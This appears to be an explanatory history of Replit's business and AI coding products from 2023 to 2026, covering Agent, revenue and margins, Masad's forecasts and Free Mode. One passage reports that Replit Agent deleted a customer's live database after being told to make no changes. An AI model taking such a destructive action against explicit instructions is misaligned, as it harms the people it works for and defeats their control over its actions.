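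Orosz was right that Replit's income could not cover its AI costs, but it could not cover staff costs either. Free hosting added to the company's expenses. In 2023, before AI for All, Replit had limited how much data its users' programs could send, partly to "cut costs". Giving everyone AI widened an existing gap between income and spending, and ending the free features would not have closed it.

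Replit was not about to run out of money either. The $97.4 million it had raised a year earlier would have covered a payroll of that size for three years, and Orosz described its financial position as strong. Replit could therefore afford to keep a free plan while it looked for business customers. The plan stayed open to new users until November 2026, when Replit began offering those who were eligible a three-day trial of Core instead.

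## From coding assistant to Replit Agent, 2024 to 2026

Four months after the layoffs, Replit released Replit Agent. Ghostwriter had suggested code that the user then had to fit into a program, run and put online. With Agent, the user describes an application in ordinary language, and the software writes the files, sets up a database, runs the program, corrects errors and publishes it online. If a gym owner wanted members to book classes online, Ghostwriter could have drafted a function to check whether a class was full, while Agent was meant to build the whole booking site.

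Masad had chosen his birthday, 5 September 2024, as the deadline. He told Sequoia Capital that at least one team member quit because they thought the product wasn't ready, and admitted that this person was "partially right". Early adopters were excited, but Agent disappointed many who tried it next, and Masad called it "kind of crappy". Replit spent the autumn improving it and ended the beta in December.

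### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it work

Replit had tried to build agents before. GPT-3 could take in so little text at once that Replit had to summarize each function the model wrote in one sentence and feed the summaries back as a record of the program so far. Newer models in 2023 stayed coherent for longer, but not long enough. In March 2024, someone on the AI team showed Masad a demo, and he felt for the first time that the idea would work.

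GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, came close, but Masad complained that OpenAI's models were "lazy". Partway through a program, they would insert a comment in place of the remaining code. Agents at the time also wrote and tested one function at a time, which he considered far too expensive.

Much of that expense comes from rereading earlier code. Suppose a program has 50 functions of 200 tokens each, so the model has to write 10,000 tokens. If it writes one function per request and reads all the earlier ones each time, it also reads 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 245,000 tokens, before any testing. Doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the reading.

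Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, could write thousands of tokens of good code in a single reply, enough for most of a small project. Anthropic limited each reply to about 8,000 tokens, though Masad remembered the limit as about 32,000. Even the lower limit would cut the 50 requests in the example to two.

Albergotti instead points to the model's record score on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. But an updated version of Sonnet achieved that score in October 2024, so it can't explain a product released in September. The updated version mattered for Replit's next step.

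The first Agent was made up of several agents. A manager, an editor and a debugger each had a separate memory, because models reasoned much worse when given more than about 32,000 tokens, regardless of their advertised limits. Ordinary code controlled many of the steps between them. Replit also devised its own way for the models to call tools, since they sometimes called tools that didn't exist. The October version of Sonnet could carry out a long series of actions without losing track of the task, so Replit moved towards a single agent, which was much simpler. In Replit's tests, new users of the second version were twice as likely to publish an app as users of the first.

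### What Replit gave up and what kept its value

Replit had hoped that its data on how people write software would give its own models an advantage, but Sonnet worked well enough without that data. By January 2025 Replit had dropped the idea of building its own foundation model (a large general model that companies adapt to many tasks), though Masad still planned to use the data to fine-tune other companies' models.

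Replit seems to have had no good alternative. Its small 2023 models were fast, but speed matters little to someone who will wait several minutes for a whole application, and a company of Replit's size could hardly have afforded to train a rival to Sonnet. Competitors could also pay to use Sonnet, though. "What is the durable moat?" Masad asked Albergotti, meaning a lasting advantage that others can't easily copy.

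Replit's biggest advantage was the platform it had spent eight years building. Someone using Claude directly would have had to rent a server from Amazon and install Python and Git (which tracks changes to code) on it. Masad thought most people would have given up by then. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, helped people write code, and Vercel hosted it, but Replit handled the code, database and hosting together.

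When a user reverts a change in Replit, the system restores the code, the database and the settings together. If the gym owner asks for waiting lists, for example, Agent changes both the code and the structure of the database. If the owner then restores only the old code, it may no longer match the database, and the site can break. A professional could repair the mismatch by hand, but someone who has never programmed probably couldn't, and Agent brought Replit many more customers of that kind.

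### Revenue, and the cost of running agents

Replit had little revenue before Agent. The Information put its annualised revenue at $2 million in August 2024, more than $32 million in February 2025 and $144 million in July 2025. The July figure came from a person close to the company. Sacra's estimate of $70 million falls between the two 2025 figures. Platformer put revenue for all of 2024 at $2.8 million.

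These figures are consistent because annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not money already earned. Annualised revenue of $144 million means Replit took in about $12 million in July 2025, more than four times what it had earned in all of 2024.

The 2024 total fits as well. At an annualised $2 million, Replit would have earned about $1.3 million from January to August. Masad told Albergotti in January 2025 that revenue had grown fivefold in six months. If monthly revenue rose steadily from about $170,000 in August to five times that in January, Replit would have earned roughly $1.6 million from September to December. The total for the year would then be about $2.9 million, very close to Platformer's figure.

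Much of the new revenue went to the companies that supplied the models. The Information reported that Replit's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, ranged from −14% to 36% during 2025. Replit therefore spent between 64 cents and $1.14 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue, whereas established software companies often spend 20 to 30 cents.

Agents are expensive because they call the model repeatedly to plan, write, test and correct code, and nobody knows in advance how many calls a request will need. In the 2026 Platformer interview, Masad complained that a prompt might cost $10 or $20, or use up a month's credits. He had trained a model to estimate the cost beforehand and said it worked surprisingly well. Replit was therefore still training models, though no longer the one that writes the code.

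Despite its thin margins, Replit raised $400 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion, three times its value six months earlier and nearly eight times its value in April 2023. The company told Platformer that it was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. That would be about $83 million a month, seven times the July 2025 rate.

### "We don't care about professional coders anymore"

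Masad said this to Albergotti in January 2025, less than a year after launching a product that corrected programmers' errors. He now wanted people who couldn't code to learn to build software with AI. But he still thought knowing a little programming was valuable and becoming more so, an idea known as "Amjad's Law".

Accounts of its doubling period differ. In Albergotti's version, the return on learning some code doubles every six months, which quadruples it in a year. Masad, presumably speaking loosely, told Platformer that returns were "doubling month over month", which would multiply them by 4,096 in a year. Neither version includes a definition of the return or a way to measure it, so it is better read as a slogan than as a forecast.

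By 2026 he had abandoned it, calling it true "up to a point". He said he had concluded in 2025, after Anthropic released its newer Claude models, that people no longer needed to code at all. He found this painful to admit after 15 years of trying to make coding easier, but said a founder who wasn't honest about it would lose the company.

Programmers attacked Masad for this, warning that people would build insecure apps and get into trouble. He replied that AI could solve any problem AI created, for example with an agent that looks for security flaws. By 2026 he was saying that security was "no longer a big issue", but also that agents were only close to writing more secure software than people do. A scanning agent can catch many common flaws, but a customer who can't read code can't tell what it missed.

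Critics also questioned the quality of AI-written code. Albergotti cites a study by Uplevel, a company that measures engineering teams' work, which found that coding assistants had made developers' code buggier without making them more productive. The study tested professionals using assistants, so it is weak evidence about beginners using agents. Albergotti's own experiment is more relevant. He stayed up most of the night building apps with AI and was amazed by the results, but still found it hard to make good software.

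The best-known failure became public in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that Agent had deleted his company's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones.

### How Masad's forecasts turned out

Replit released Agent seven months later than Masad had hoped in February 2023. At another point, according to Albergotti, he said such a product might not be possible this decade. He has given different accounts of how confident he was in 2024. He told Albergotti that he hadn't been sure Agent would work when he set up the team to build it, but later told Sequoia Capital that he "knew in my bones" it was the way to go, and that this was part of the reason for the layoffs.

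He made his boldest forecast in May 2025. *AI coding startup Replit CEO says companies soon won’t need software developers* (Jones, 2025) reports that he described startup founders who had gone three months without hiring an engineer. He said they couldn't yet run an entire company that way, but "that might be a year, 18 months away", which meant between May and November 2026.

By then, Replit's engineers were leaving much of the coding to AI. Masad told Platformer that they looked at code only when it was about to go live, and that the company was increasingly automating that review too. Replit had also claimed, based on its own measurements, that each engineer was shipping nearly three times as much code as six months earlier with no loss of quality, though Masad conceded that more code isn't always better.

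On 17 November 2026, Replit (2026) launched Missions, in which a group of agents works towards a goal within a set budget. Replit's example is DataCat, a system for monitoring its applications, which the agents built in two days on a budget of $3,000. The agents tested DataCat against performance and reliability targets, but Replit hasn't shown how it compares with the commercial products it might replace.

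But Replit still expects its customers to have engineers. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) describes a tool that lets designers and support staff propose changes to their company's main product, while engineers control what ships. The forecast was about startups, so this doesn't refute it, and a few founders may well be running small companies without an engineer. But the forecast was too early for larger companies, which Masad now calls Replit's big opportunity.

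### Free Mode and the 2023 offer

With Free Mode, in August 2026, Replit went beyond free code completion and gave away a limited amount of work by Agent itself.

| | AI for All, October 2023 | Free Mode, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is free | Code completion and other basic features | Agent, which can build and edit complete apps |
| Who gets it | All users | Users of the free Starter plan and the paid Core and Pro plans |
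| Whose model does the work | Replit's own, for completion | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Who bears the cost | Replit, which ran the model itself | Replit, which presumably pays OpenAI for each use |

The new offer is far more useful to someone who can't code, which answers the main weakness of the old one.

OpenAI made the change affordable by cutting Luna's price by 80% on 30 July. Catasta, by then Replit's president, credits this cut in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’* (Forlini, 2026) and adds that many tasks don't need the most capable models. Replit had lowered its costs in 2023 by training a small model, but in 2026 it relied on a discount that OpenAI could withdraw.

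Free Mode's allowance on Core and Pro resets every five hours and has a weekly cap, according to Replit's help page *free agent mode*. New users who get the Core trial instead of Starter may never have free AI without a subscription.

Free Mode can also lead to paid work. Catasta says the agent switches automatically to a stronger model when a task needs one, then returns to Free Mode as soon as it can. According to the help page, Replit charges nothing unless the user agrees, and a user who declines can continue in Free Mode. A week after the launch, Replit extended this approach by choosing a model for each task (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). Replit said that in its own tests this produced work of the same quality for 65% less than the previous version of its most expensive mode. If that figure holds in ordinary use, routing could do more for Replit's margins than any single price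 cut.

### Choosing between suppliers

Replit no longer has its own models, so it limits its dependence on any one supplier by using several. Replit Design, a tool it launched in 2026, offers Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Masad told Platformer that Kimi had become better at design than Claude.

Some of these suppliers also compete with Replit. Anthropic sells Claude Design and Claude Code, a coding agent that Masad says copied Replit's. According to the German news report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026), in October 2026 Masad declared the partnership with Anthropic over and said that OpenAI's models gave consistently better results for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI. However, insiders said the partnership was continuing.

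Agent was still using Anthropic's models weeks later. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026), an entry on an outage-tracking site, reproduces a notice from 2 December in which Replit said it was fixing a fault with the models.
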